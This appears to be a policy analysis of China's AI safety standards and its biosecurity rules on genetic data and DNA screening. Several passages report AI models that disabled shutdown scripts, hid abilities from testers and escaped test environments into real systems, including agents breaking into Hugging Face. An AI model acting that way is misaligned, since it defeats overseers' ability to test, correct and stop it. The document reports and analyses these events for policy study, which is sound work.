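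One strength of the standard is that its 90% mark applies to what the model produces before any other software processes it, so a company can't pass by filtering the output of a model that would otherwise fail. It has to change the model's own behaviour, and some of that change will remain when the company publishes the weights. China Media Project asked three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. DeepSeek's model, accessed through the outside provider OpenRouter, and Zhipu's model gave stock replies about government support for ethnic cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some programmes while praising official ones. This was only one question, but DeepSeek's answer suggests that political training can persist when someone else hosts the model. If the tests required companies to train models to refuse dangerous biology requests, those refusals could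 also persist in published weights, at least until a user removed them.

### Weapons, malware and self-replication

The 2025 standard does not mention biological weapons, chemical weapons, malware written by a model, or self-replication anywhere in its 31 risks, notes or test methods. It does include instructions for companies to look for hidden backdoors in a model and monitor attempts to attack it, but these measures protect the model from its users without making it safer for other people.

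A company could interpret some of the listed risks to include weapons. Step-by-step help with a pathogen might count as endangering another person's health, or as "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". "Promotion of terrorism" fits less well, because a technical protocol can be useful to a terrorist without promoting anything. China Media Project examined sample questions that one of the main bodies behind the standard helped to write. The questions on terrorism and extremism include academic research and public artworks as possible violations. Developers who relied on such examples to define terrorism would have little reason to test their models on virology.

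TC260's 2024 document did warn about the missing dangers, and also about AI that deceives humans or modifies itself. But the warning was in Chapter 4, and the assessment covered only Chapters 5 to 8. An appendix listed the same 31 risks, which did not include weapons or self-replication. A company could therefore complete the 2024 assessment without asking its model any questions about pathogens.

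The deletion thus removed a warning and left the tests largely as they were. It may still matter, because officials could have cited the warning if they wanted a company to run such tests. The drafters may have thought the subject belonged in another document, such as the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, or they may have removed a duty that nobody knew how to measure. Industry may also have influenced the decision. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped draft the standard, and according to China Media Project, 10 of the 17 signatories of a December 2024 industry pledge on AI safety had input, but no evidence shows that the companies asked for the deletion.

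The standard may even discourage caution. It tells companies to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously seek illegal content, and to answer all others. Someone who wants to enhance a virus can phrase each question as ordinary microbiology, and a company that refused those questions would be departing from the standard's wording. The pressure to answer them is probably weak in practice, though. The bank of test questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, culture, history and similar subjects, but it need not cover biology, so a company could refuse many virology questions and still pass.

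### Identity checks and foreign services

Article 26 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to obtain users' true identities before providing internet access, telephone accounts, domain names, or services such as publishing information and instant messaging, and to refuse service to anyone who does not comply. A chatbot that answers its user in private does not clearly fit any of these categories, and the 2023 measures require only a service agreement with registered users. But a company that registers people by mobile number can rely on the telephone operator's earlier identity check. Under the July 2026 rules, providers of human-like services must also collect users' ages and, where needed, the details of a guardian or emergency contact.

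Knowing who a user is helps investigators only if they also have a record of what that person did. The law requires operators to keep network logs for at least six months and to assist the police and state security agencies in criminal investigations. These logs cover network operations and security incidents, so they need not contain whole conversations. The 2023 measures also prohibit companies from unlawfully keeping identifiable records of what users type. Investigators may therefore be able to show that a suspect used a chatbot but not what the suspect asked, unless the company had already flagged the account and saved the exchange.

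Suspending accounts can make an unreliable refusal system safer. If each new wording of a dangerous question has an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tries 20 wordings has a 64% chance of at least one success, compared with 23% for someone who loses the account after five. TC260's 2024 document required measures such as suspension after three forbidden inputs in a row or five in a day. The 2025 standard lets each company set its own threshold. Under both, the software must recognise inputs as forbidden before it can count them, and the keyword library covers the same 17 political and discrimination risks as the refusal bank.

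Article 20 of the 2023 measures requires the CAC to have other bodies take "technical measures" against foreign services that break Chinese rules. Article 52 of the Cybersecurity Law requires the same for prohibited information from abroad. Blocking makes it harder for someone refused by a Chinese chatbot to turn to a foreign one, though software can get round the block. It can also increase risk if the foreign service is better at refusing biological questions than the Chinese services that replace it.

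### Penalties and enforcement

The heaviest relevant fines are for failing to remove forbidden information. Under Article 69 of the Cybersecurity Law, an operator that fails to stop transmitting the information, delete it, keep records or report it can be fined RMB 50,000 to 500,000. If the operator refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious, the fine rises to as much as RMB 2 million. If the consequences are exceptionally severe, it can reach RMB 10 million, about $1.5 million. Authorities can also close the app and fine the responsible managers up to RMB 1 million each. Failing to check identities carries a fine of up to RMB 500,000.

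By comparison, the July 2026 rules cap their own fines at RMB 200,000, even when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. That cap applies only where no higher law sets a penalty, and Chinese ministries have limited power to impose fines, so the difference does not simply reflect official priorities. For a large AI company, an order to suspend its service is probably a greater threat than any of these fines. The 2023 measures allow such an order when a provider refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious.

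The published enforcement figures concern content. 24.kg, again citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Chinese regulators removed about 960,000 items of "illegal or harmful" material in three months. This is strong evidence of active policing, but the figure does not separate political posts from fraud or pornography, or show how many items came from chatbots or whether any concerned weapons. It also does not show what happened before models launched. To judge whether filing prevents dangerous releases, researchers would need to know how many applications the CAC rejected or sent back, which tests those models had failed, and what the companies changed.

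Regulators also may not apply the standard strictly. According to 24.kg, the Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing is trying not to put too much pressure on an industry that competes with America's. The editors at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published an English translation of the standard, question whether regulators can enforce its more stringent parts when Chinese companies are competing so fiercely and replacing their models so quickly.

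## What officials and rule-writers say the AI rules are for

The security standard for public chatbots contains no test for weapons knowledge, which is consistent with the view that the rules exist for regime security. But the standards committee TC260 has published guidance on biological weapons and on AI that escapes human control, and China's leaders now use some of the same language. Guidance and speeches are good evidence of which dangers officials have noticed, how they describe them and which experts they consult, but weak evidence of enforcement or any effect on risk. Many of the speeches also had foreign audiences, and sounding responsible can improve a government's standing abroad.

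### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it in September 2025 and September 2026, under the CAC's guidance. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that TC260 released that year's edition jointly with the national computer emergency team. The 2025 edition's acknowledgments name government-linked technical bodies, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) credits the 2026 edition to a similar group, which included the CAC's data and technology centre. The framework is therefore roughly what regulators, state engineers and large AI companies could agree on.

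The Framework is not legally binding. The CAC's announcement of the 2025 edition, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, describes it as a technical document of the committee.

| Danger | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons knowledge | AI may help non-experts design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Developers should exclude sensitive data from training and trace high-risk uses | Explains how models acquire such knowledge and how terrorists might retrieve more. Repeats the advice to exclude sensitive data |
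| Open-source misuse | Flaws in a base model can spread to models built on it. Encourages open-source release | Adds that criminals could more easily train "malicious models". Calls for better assessment of how flaws spread |
| Loss of control | AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans | Adds a possible sudden leap in intelligence. Recommends human control at critical stages and emergency shutdown mechanisms |

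The passage on weapons in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* changed less between 2024 and 2025 than the commentary on it suggests. Version 1.0 (2024) already described the danger and included the main remedy, keeping weapons data out of training, though it did not specify which data counted as sensitive or who should check. Sheehan and Singer describe the 2025 version as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that AI training takes in knowledge with both civilian and military uses.

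The 2025 drafters added an account of how misuse might happen. According to People's Daily Online's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, they warned that models often train on broad datasets containing basic weapons knowledge, and that some also use retrieval tools, which search outside documents and feed the results to the model. A model that had learned only ordinary microbiology could use such a tool to find a paper on culturing a pathogen and then explain it. Filtering the training data would not prevent this, because the model finds the paper after training.

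The change was larger on open-weight models. The 2024 edition recommended open-source release as a way to secure China's supply of AI technology. Sheehan and Singer call the 2025 edition the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, though they find its remedy of more assessment unsatisfying. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is more direct, acknowledging that users may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards and that developers cannot repair every copy. The same paragraph criticises closed models as hard for outsiders to audit. The rule-writers thus accept the main premise of the displacement objection, that safeguards may not hold once a model has been downloaded.

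Loss of control also became more prominent in the document. In 2024 it was the last risk listed, under "ethical risks", and the technical measures under that heading dealt with discrimination and with emergency controls for AI in key sectors. In 2025 the drafters made preventing loss of control a governing principle and suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" to halt systems quickly in extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a law and cybersecurity scholar at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the new principle was meant to guard against runaway risks to human survival.

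By 2026 the drafters were describing possible risks and also citing industry reports of models that had disabled shutdown scripts, hidden their abilities from testers, or broken out of a test environment into real outside systems. The new edition also calls for research into shared norms on catastrophic AI risks, and its preface says that AI's ability to improve itself needs watching.

Political and commercial concerns remain in the text alongside these dangers. The 2024 edition lists threats to "ideological security" and the use of AI for "cognitive warfare", which includes spreading fake news and interfering in other countries' affairs. The 2026 edition keeps both, according to a commentary in OhmyNews, a South Korean news site. Both editions also classify foreign export restrictions as an AI safety risk because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. The list has grown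 without losing its political items, so its length is little evidence of which risks regulators would put first.

SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes a system that could eventually require a ranking of AI risks. The 2025 edition introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use an AI system, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates. A specialist biology model with few users might rank low on scale but high on the danger of where it is used. Whether the system would rate that model as high-risk depends on how later standards weight each factor.

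### From guidance to duties for AI agents

Officials have come closest to setting specific duties for AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Under the policy, developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. Users should know which decisions an agent makes on its own and keep the final say.

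Under the policy, if an agent that maintains a company's computers starts deleting customer records, the developer should have tools to notice this, stop the agent and restore the records. It is less clear how binding the policy is. The Standard calls its contents "rules", while The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, another version of the Reuters report, calls them "guidelines". A duty to "improve" an ability is also hard to enforce without a minimum level.

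A mandatory national standard could supply one. China has begun drafting such a standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters would be the first in the world. Unlike the chatbot standard, it would bind companies directly. TC260 also has a new working group on AI security. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) reports that the group has 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and that two mandatory standards projects were introduced at its first meeting.

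TC260's earlier research suggests what an agent standard might contain. The committee's 90-page report on agents identifies eleven threats, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Most are near-term operational problems, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools, and failures that spread from one system to another. The report also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. A stop mechanism built for a faulty office assistant might also be useful against a more dangerous system, if that system could not disable it.

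None of this would do much to stop a user who wants to cause harm. If an agent follows a terrorist's instructions to order laboratory supplies, nobody has lost operational control, and giving the user the final say leaves the decision with the terrorist. Rules against loss of control therefore need different tests from rules against misuse, and Beijing has made more visible progress on loss of control.

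In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which belongs to the industry ministry, added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Regulators could adopt the benchmark's questions, but a company doesn't have to pass it to file a chatbot with regulators. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* points out that TC260's official 2025 emergency guidelines for AI incidents do not explicitly address the risks of the most advanced models.

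### What the leaders have said

Senior leaders were talking about the dangers of AI before the 2026 incidents. In early 2025, Ding Xuexiang, the Party's top official for science and technology, said in Davos that unchecked competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a probable but neglected threat. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that he compared safety controls to the brakes a driver needs before accelerating. That April, the scientist Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI. At a Shanghai conference in July, he warned that self-improving AI systems could escape control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The leadership therefore had access to someone with that concern, though he may not have raised it in the briefing.

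In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang warned in Dalian that humanity might lose control of AI if governments delayed regulation, according to OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), an AI-generated summary. In July Xi Jinping attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai for the first time. He said there that AI should "always remain under human control" and asked the authorities to pay close attention to its intrinsic and derivative risks, two of the categories the Framework has used since 2025. The overlap suggests that Xi's speechwriters and the technical drafters share a vocabulary, but it doesn't show who took it from whom.

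The warnings became more specific in September. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over advanced models that bypass test environments and attack real systems outside. OpenAI agents had done this in July, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August the Chinese model Kimi K3 got round the restrictions of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute. According to the headline of the 10 September issue of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the regulator also flagged risks from AI combined with biology.

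In an article of 13 September, state security minister Chen Yixin wrote that advanced American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure, and he called for stronger AI security. At least in the examples Reuters reported, he was concerned with foreign capability, whereas Wang was concerned with what a model from any country might do without authorisation. Chen's article is consistent with the view that officials take dangerous AI seriously because it threatens the state, and it gives no particular reason to restrict Chinese models that foreigners download.

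Chinese officials have also been reluctant to accept American remedies. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, after the heads of several US companies called for slower development in mid-September, China Daily called the appeal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. Global Times attacked Anthropic's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". A day later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for prompt safeguards to prevent AI from getting out of control, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). Beijing can sincerely fear AI and still distrust a rival's proposal to slow it down. But it has also spent 2026 pushing AI into every industry, which suggests that officials see the danger as manageable or distant.

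Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that advanced AI could escape human control, but gives the problem medium-to-low priority because it considers this unlikely to happen soon. The newsletter also notes that the government's November 2025 white paper on arms control discusses AI and dual-use chemicals but not other ways that AI might help people develop weapons of mass destruction or misuse cyber tools. The white paper came out two months after the Framework expanded its passage on biological weapons, so concern about these risks had not spread evenly through the government.

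### China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

The UK and the United States created government institutes that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. China's self-described counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied its origins in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and Party documents.

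Singer and colleagues describe a coalition of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua University. Its members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Its leading figures include the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. They can raise concerns about catastrophic risk with senior officials, and Singer and colleagues think that several of them sincerely hold those concerns. In March 2026, after talks in Munich with American and European organisations, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy published papers on how terrorists and other non-state actors might misuse AI.

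CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions. Singer and colleagues reported in June 2025 that it was not testing models itself. Some of its members were, including for whether a model could advise on making dangerous chemicals, but the quality of their tests was sometimes unclear. The association's relationship with the government was also unclear, though its leaders credibly claimed official support. Because CnAISDA has no testing role and cannot stop a release, it can reduce risk only by persuading those who can do these things.

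Singer and colleagues argue that the government backs CnAISDA mostly because it wants to take part in global discussions, and that economic growth remains the priority at home. CnAISDA's international role may also shrink. Geopolitechs predicted in 2025 that a new world AI organisation would replace it as China's main body for international AI safety work. The 2026 Framework fits this prediction, since its principle on international cooperation names the World AI Cooperation Organization as an authoritative platform.

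### The dispute over motive

China Media Project argues that foreigners misread China by assuming that "AI safety" means the same thing there as it does to them. Its main evidence is the 2025 chatbot standard and the related sample questions, which treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and negative foreign opinion of China as a possible national security risk. Researcher Alex Colville tested a model from Zhipu, a company that regularly attends international safety meetings, with one of the sample questions, about Taiwan's democratisation. The model's answer was that no such process existed. Colville concludes that political control comes first, even for companies that have signed safety pledges written in international language.

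Sheehan and Singer say that controlling politically sensitive content is the core driver of China's binding AI rules, and they do not expect that to change. But they argue that concern about weapons, open models and loss of control is also growing, and that China tends to turn technical guidance into binding standards quickly. Geopolitechs is more doubtful, observing in 2025 that the CAC had not rushed to issue new binding AI rules and that many academic discussions seemed to have little effect on policy.

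The two sides rely mostly on different documents. China Media Project examines the standard behind the filing process, so it has the stronger evidence on what companies must do today. Sheehan and Singer have better evidence on what rule-writers worry about, and the events of 2026 have supported them on loss of control. Their case is weaker on biological and chemical weapons, because TC260 dropped its warning about them from the chatbot standard, then expanded on the subject in voluntary guidance.

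Two scientists who had written with Singer and Sheehan on international AI safety also contributed to the chatbot standard, according to China Media Project. Colville takes this as a sign that the standard reflects mainstream Chinese thinking. Their involvement shows that an expert can be concerned about catastrophic risk and still work on political controls, so attending a safety conference is weak evidence of which tests that expert will support at home.

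Tse, whose organisation promotes international work on AI safety, says that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and prioritise them. The Framework's list of risks supports his claim of agreement. But the tests a company runs before a launch depend on which risks are prioritised, so companies could still do no biological testing even if experts in both countries list the same risks.

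An AI system that escaped human control would escape the Party's control too, so regime security and public safety require much the same rules against this danger. The two motives differ most over harm abroad. A government concerned mainly with its own survival has less reason to stop a foreign criminal from misusing a Chinese model, unless the damage might reach China or provoke retaliation.

Rules that burden Chinese companies would reveal more about Beijing's priorities than further speeches. In 2023 Chinese companies delayed chatbot launches for months while the CAC finished its generative AI rules, which shows that Beijing will accept commercial delay, at least when the rules cover political content. A compulsory biology test in the filing process would be better evidence of a wider aim, because it would burden companies without helping the censors.

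## What the biological rules cover

The filing tests for Chinese chatbots do not cover biological weapons, so China relies largely on its rules on samples, laboratories and exports to prevent a biological attack. The rules on human genetic resources determine who may take blood from a Chinese patient for research, store it, sequence the DNA and send the results abroad. Separate laws cover viruses and bacteria.

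### How the human genetic rules developed

Around 1996, several American research teams began travelling to China to look for genes linked to complex diseases. Samples were cheap to collect, and the population was large and genetically diverse. According to Yang, in *Geopolitics and Strategic Competition Behind U.S.-China Genomic Data Policies*, the visits alarmed Chinese scientists. In July 1997 the geneticist Tan Jiazhen wrote to President Jiang Zemin, asking the government to protect the country's genetic resources and speed up development of its own gene-based drug industry. In Yang's account, Tan's concerns were scientific and commercial. The science and health ministries issued the interim measures the following year.

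*Beijing's Asymmetric Securitization of Genomic Data*, by Nye and Sun, describes how the 1998 measures asserted state sovereignty over the material and required approval to collect it, send it abroad or use it in international projects. Yang found no public enforcement of the measures for more than a decade.

The State Council replaced the measures in 2019, which Nye and Sun attribute largely to the scandal over the scientist He Jiankui's gene-edited babies. The new regulation requires licences at four stages (collection, storage, use and transfer abroad) and was the first to cover data as well as samples. Article 7 bars foreign organisations, and companies they control, from collecting or storing Chinese genetic resources in China or sending them abroad. A foreign company must work with a Chinese partner, and Article 24 gives that partner full access to all the data and a backup copy. The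 two sides must also jointly own any resulting patents (Morgan Lewis, *Strategic Compliance*, 2026), which helps Chinese industry but does not make samples safer.

The Biosecurity Law added national legislation in 2021. Article 57 requires a Chinese organisation to report to the government and submit a backup copy before giving human genetic information to a foreign organisation or individual. Nye and Sun report that Articles 79 and 80 set fines of up to RMB 5 million for unauthorised collection, storage or use in international cooperation, and up to RMB 10 million for violations by foreigners. The higher figure matches the largest fine in the Cybersecurity Law for failing to remove forbidden content. A 2021 change to the criminal code made it a crime to illegally collect or traffic in human genetic resources.

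The science ministry's 2023 implementing rules then narrowed the system. Article 2 excludes clinical records, medical images, and protein and metabolic data from the definition of human genetic information. The ministry also raised the approval threshold for population studies from 500 people to 3,000. In its published explanation, the ministry said officials should keep firm control where it was needed and lift it elsewhere, while protecting national biosecurity.

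The number of licences then fell from 6,900 in 2022 to 5,382 in 2023 and 2,214 in 2024, according to Song, Liu and Meng (2025) in *Statistic tells*. They attribute the decline to the narrower definition and to rules that let applicants combine several requests into one. International cooperation accounted for 1,871 of the 2024 licences, or about 85%, so by then the system mainly supervised research with foreign partners.

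### Who may collect, store and export

The National Health Commission, which took over the system in 2024, published a draft revision of the implementing rules on 8 May 2026. The draft would keep the ban on foreign collection and storage.

| Activity | Who may do it | What the May 2026 draft would require |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting samples or data | Chinese organisations | Approval for population studies of more than 10,000 people, or for families and regions on an official list |
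| Running a sample bank for research | Chinese organisations | Approval and an annual report |
| International research | Chinese and foreign partners, applying together | Approval; the Chinese side takes part throughout and receives all the data |
| Clinical trials for approval to sell a product in China, with no samples leaving | Chinese and foreign partners, applying together | Filing, normally confirmed the same day if no genetic information leaves either |
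| Sending samples abroad | Chinese organisations | Approval and a certificate for customs |
| Giving genetic data to foreigners | The Chinese owner of the data | An advance report, a backup copy and an assessment of potential risks |
| Publishing data or presenting it at a conference | The Chinese owner of the data | Deposit with the state bioinformation centre beforehand |

Ordinary medical care, blood donation, criminal investigations and doping tests follow other laws. For research, the requirements depend heavily on whether there is a foreign partner, even when the samples pose the same risk. For example, a Shanghai hospital studying the DNA of 2,000 diabetes patients on its own would need no collection approval under the draft. If a Swiss drug company joined the study, the hospital would need approval for international cooperation. To mail leftover blood to Basel, it would also need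 either a further approval or an export plan in the same application.

Article 39 would require researchers to submit data to the China National Center for Bioinformation, a state archive in Beijing, before disclosing it in a paper or at an academic conference. Submission would count as the advance report, so researchers would not have to wait for permission. Data that is already public would be exempt.

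Commentators disagree about whether this loosens or tightens control. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *China's HGR Draft Rules Signal Regulatory Easing*, see it as simplifying a procedure that can now take one or two weeks. Nye and Sun see it as an attempt to expand the state's access to genetic information and build a central repository. By February 2026 the centre's main archive held more than 100 petabytes of data from 1,272 institutions. Gu and colleagues better describe what would change for researchers, who already have to report in advance and submit a copy. But Nye and Sun are right that the state would keep its copy, and a central archive may make such copies easier to use.

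The draft would also loosen some other rules and tighten others. It would count a company as foreign only if foreigners held at least 50% of it, replacing a broader test that also covered control through contracts or veto rights. It would raise the collection threshold and, as Morgan Lewis reads it, drop a separate security review for sensitive genetic data. But it would forbid researchers to split a large project into smaller ones to avoid approval, and partners in an approved international project could share data without a separate report only if their application had named the foreign recipient. Morgan Lewis describes the exclusion of clinical and protein data as a further relaxation, but the 2023 rules already excluded them.

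Thibaut (2026), in *Balancing openness and control*, calls the overall approach "managed openness". Routine clinical cooperation becomes easier, but the state keeps a veto over genomic data it considers strategic. This term describes the draft better than "tightening" or "deregulation" alone.

The final rules have been in force since 11 November 2026. Xinhua's *China issues revised rules on management of human genetic resources* (2026) confirms that they still ban foreign collection and require approval to export samples. The final text has 61 articles, one more than the draft. Li reports that the chapter on exports and foreign access to data includes simplified procedures, but neither report mentions the deposit rule or the 10,000-person threshold. Article 39 may have changed, so it is best treated as a proposal until the final wording is compared with the draft.

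### What officials have punished

The science ministry published six penalties under the old measures between 2015 and 2018. Yang describes three of the cases:

| Company | What it did | Harm the penalty addressed |
|---|---|---|
| BGI, a Chinese gene-sequencing company | Sent human genetic data abroad over the internet without permission | Loss of state control over the data, and possibly of donors' privacy |
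| WuXi AppTec, a Chinese contract research company | Exported human serum labelled as dog serum | Evasion of export approval, with a possible risk to people handling the serum |
| AstraZeneca, a British-Swedish drug company | Passed leftover samples to outside partners and did research beyond its permit | Unapproved use of samples, possibly beyond what donors had agreed to |

As Yang describes them, none of these offences involved a cultured pathogen or a weapon. The WuXi AppTec case comes closest to biosafety, because human blood products can carry human infections and a false label could lead workers to take the wrong precautions. That would have endangered a few workers, far fewer people than a catastrophe would.

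Song and colleagues count eight penalties from 2015 to 2020, the last two for false application documents, and none from 2021 to 2024. But they found two criminal cases from those later years. One defendant had arranged for pregnant women's blood to be sent to Hong Kong to test the fetus's sex. The other had forged hospital and ethics-committee seals to obtain a permit.

Even a few penalties may have deterred large companies and universities. The bioinformatician Yves Moreau told a US congressional commission that "essentially zero genetic data" seems to leave China without a licence, and that few licences are granted (Moreau, 2026, *Statement for the Record for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*). His claim that few are granted is hard to reconcile with the 1,871 international cooperation licences in 2024, though Song and colleagues count only ten separate permits to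 export samples that year. More exports may have been approved if some cooperation licences included an export plan.

Smugglers have been harder to deter. The blood-sample network that customs officers in Guangzhou broke up in 2025 had operated in 23 provincial-level regions and earned more than 30 million yuan, according to Global Times. That is roughly 300 yuan per sample, which would be consistent with a trade in consumer tests like the one in the Hong Kong case, although Global Times does not say what the samples were for. AstraZeneca has permits and a large Chinese business to lose, but a terrorist would have neither and so would be more like the smugglers.

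### Where the rules touch a pathogen threat

A biological attack could be prevented at several stages before anyone releases a pathogen. The human genetic rules apply at some of these stages, but usually not to the material an attacker would use.

| Stage | Human genetic rules | Other Chinese rules | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence data | Cover human sequences | Data laws, if officials classify the data as important | The human rules do not cover viral or bacterial sequences |
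| Design tools | Cover Chinese human data used to build a tool | Filing, for public AI services | A tool built on other data and used privately |
| DNA orders | No general duty to screen orders | General biosecurity duties; tracing of listed equipment and biological agents | No express national screening duty as of September 2025 |
| Laboratory work | Cover human samples used in research | Pathogen-laboratory licensing; approval or filing of riskier biotechnology research | Effect depends on how officials classify and inspect the work |
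| Transfer abroad | Cover human samples and data | Dual-use export controls; a proposed ban on exporting some pathogen techniques | A person may take knowledge abroad without a formal transfer |

China's human genetic rules cover human samples and human genetic information, but not the genomes of viruses found in those samples. An official guide, *Scope and procedures for prior reporting of China's human genetic resources information*, lists human genes, genomes and related disease information, and exempts data that contain no such genetic information. A hospital would need approval to mail a patient's blood to a foreign laboratory, but the human genetic rules would not stop it from publishing the genome of a virus it sequenced from that blood.

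The rules can therefore cover some dangerous material by accident. Blood infected with a virus needs a permit to cross the border, even if the official who issues it is thinking only about Chinese DNA. The same virus grown without human material needs no permit under these rules, and the May draft also excludes human fluids and swabs that contain no cells. Pathogen and export laws may still apply in both cases. During an epidemic, requiring permits for patients' blood could delay foreign scientists trying to help, so the draft would allow emergency approval within five working days of a complete application.

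The rules also affect AI design tools only indirectly. Chinese controls may keep large sets of Chinese genomes out of foreign models, and Thibaut notes that health-AI companies face both data-transfer rules and AI rules on lawful training data. But a foreign developer can use public viral data to train a tool that designs viral proteins, without using Chinese genomes.

### Weapons aimed at one population

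One security argument for restricting access to human genetic data is that an enemy could use it to build a weapon that harms one population more than others. If such a weapon were possible, its designers would need to know which genetic differences to target, and restricting access to large Chinese datasets would make finding them slower and more expensive.

The evidence for an immediate danger is weak. Yang reports that experts regard genetic weapons as "a distant prospect, at best", and says that American concern about genomic data is mainly economic. Moreau also treats human genomic data mainly as a privacy and economic issue, but warns that its future risks are hard to assess. Human populations overlap genetically, so a weapon aimed at one would probably harm many people outside it and miss many within it. A terrorist or state using a pathogen that infects people generally would not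 need population data.

Some relevant data is already outside China. Moreau describes a forensic database in Germany with profiles of 132,000 men from across China. These profiles cover only markers on the Y chromosome and reveal much less than full genomes, so they would not replace the datasets that China restricts. But people of Chinese descent also live in many countries where Chinese law does not apply, and researchers there can sequence their DNA.

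The May draft gives little sign that regulators consider population-targeted weapons a pressing danger. It appeared to remove the security review for genetic data from families with unusual inherited traits, populations in particular regions, and sequencing projects involving more than 500 people. An official worried about such weapons would have good reason to keep that review. The draft would retain other protections for the data, including approval for international research and a risk assessment before data goes to foreigners.

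A country that restricts access to its data protects only its own population. Nye and Sun argue that Chinese institutions can use open American and allied data while foreigners do not have comparable access to Chinese data, and that this imbalance could eventually support applications tailored to specific populations. They cite a Reuters investigation that found the China National GeneBank in Shenzhen held genomic data from more than 500 women who had taken BGI's prenatal test abroad. BGI denied giving data from the test to Chinese authorities for defence or national security purposes.

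Reuters also reported that BGI had developed the test with military institutions, a claim that Moreau calls a stretch. He found that 25 of 6,935 research articles involving BGI had co-authors from the Chinese military, and that most of those 25 described ordinary medical research. These ties are a reason to protect patients' privacy, but they are not evidence of a weapons project.

The harm to medicine is easier to observe. The China Kadoorie Biobank, a health study run by Oxford University and Chinese partners, recruited about 512,000 adults, and the UK Biobank has about half a million participants. Moreau found more than 500 publications linked to the Chinese study and more than 16,000 linked to the British one. He considers China's restrictions on sharing genetic data a key possible explanation, though his count was rough and other differences between the studies may also matter. If the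 restrictions explain even part of the gap, China is giving up some medical knowledge now for protection against a weapon that may never exist.

### DNA orders

Gene synthesis companies can screen orders to stop someone who tries to buy dangerous genetic material instead of obtaining a sample of a pathogen. *基因合成筛查的机制及应用* (Wang, Sun and Zhang, 2025), a review by researchers at Tianjin University, describes how screening works in the United States. The supplier compares an order with a database of sequences of concern. If it finds a match, it checks whether the customer and the intended use are legitimate. It puts suspicious orders on hold and reports them to the authorities.

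As of September 2025, no Chinese national law clearly required DNA suppliers or equipment makers to screen orders and customers, according to Wang and colleagues. Some companies screen anyway because the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry association with about 40 members, requires its members to do so. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, June 2026) names the United States, the European Union, New Zealand and the United Kingdom as examples of places where screening is central to biosecurity policy. China is not among the examples, which is weak evidence that it had not introduced a requirement by then.

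China is not the only country without a specific law. Wang and colleagues describe the American guidelines as non-binding too, although the US government has used federal research funding to encourage compliance. Chinese regulators could try to use existing duties in a similar way. The Biosecurity Law makes organisations responsible for the safety of their biotechnology work and requires buyers to register certain equipment and biological agents so that officials can trace them. Wang and colleagues suggest that screening could help companies meet these duties. But a supplier could reasonably object that a general duty to manage risk does not specify which sequences to check or when to refuse a customer.

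Wang and colleagues call for China to build its own screening system soon, partly to prevent misuse and partly to protect Chinese control. They object that the customer checks on screening platforms based on American guidelines can extend US export restrictions to other countries. They also worry about who controls the data in Chinese customers' orders, and suggest screening orders locally first. In this case, concern for sovereignty could lead China to adopt a measure that directly reduces catastrophic risk.

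A separate Chinese system would work less well if it did not share warnings with foreign ones, because a customer refused in Shanghai could try a supplier in another country that did not know about the refusal. Many suppliers may not screen at all. Zakaria and colleagues report that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known providers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Chinese companies supply made-to-order genes internationally, so a Chinese requirement could protect people abroad, but only if it also covered export orders.

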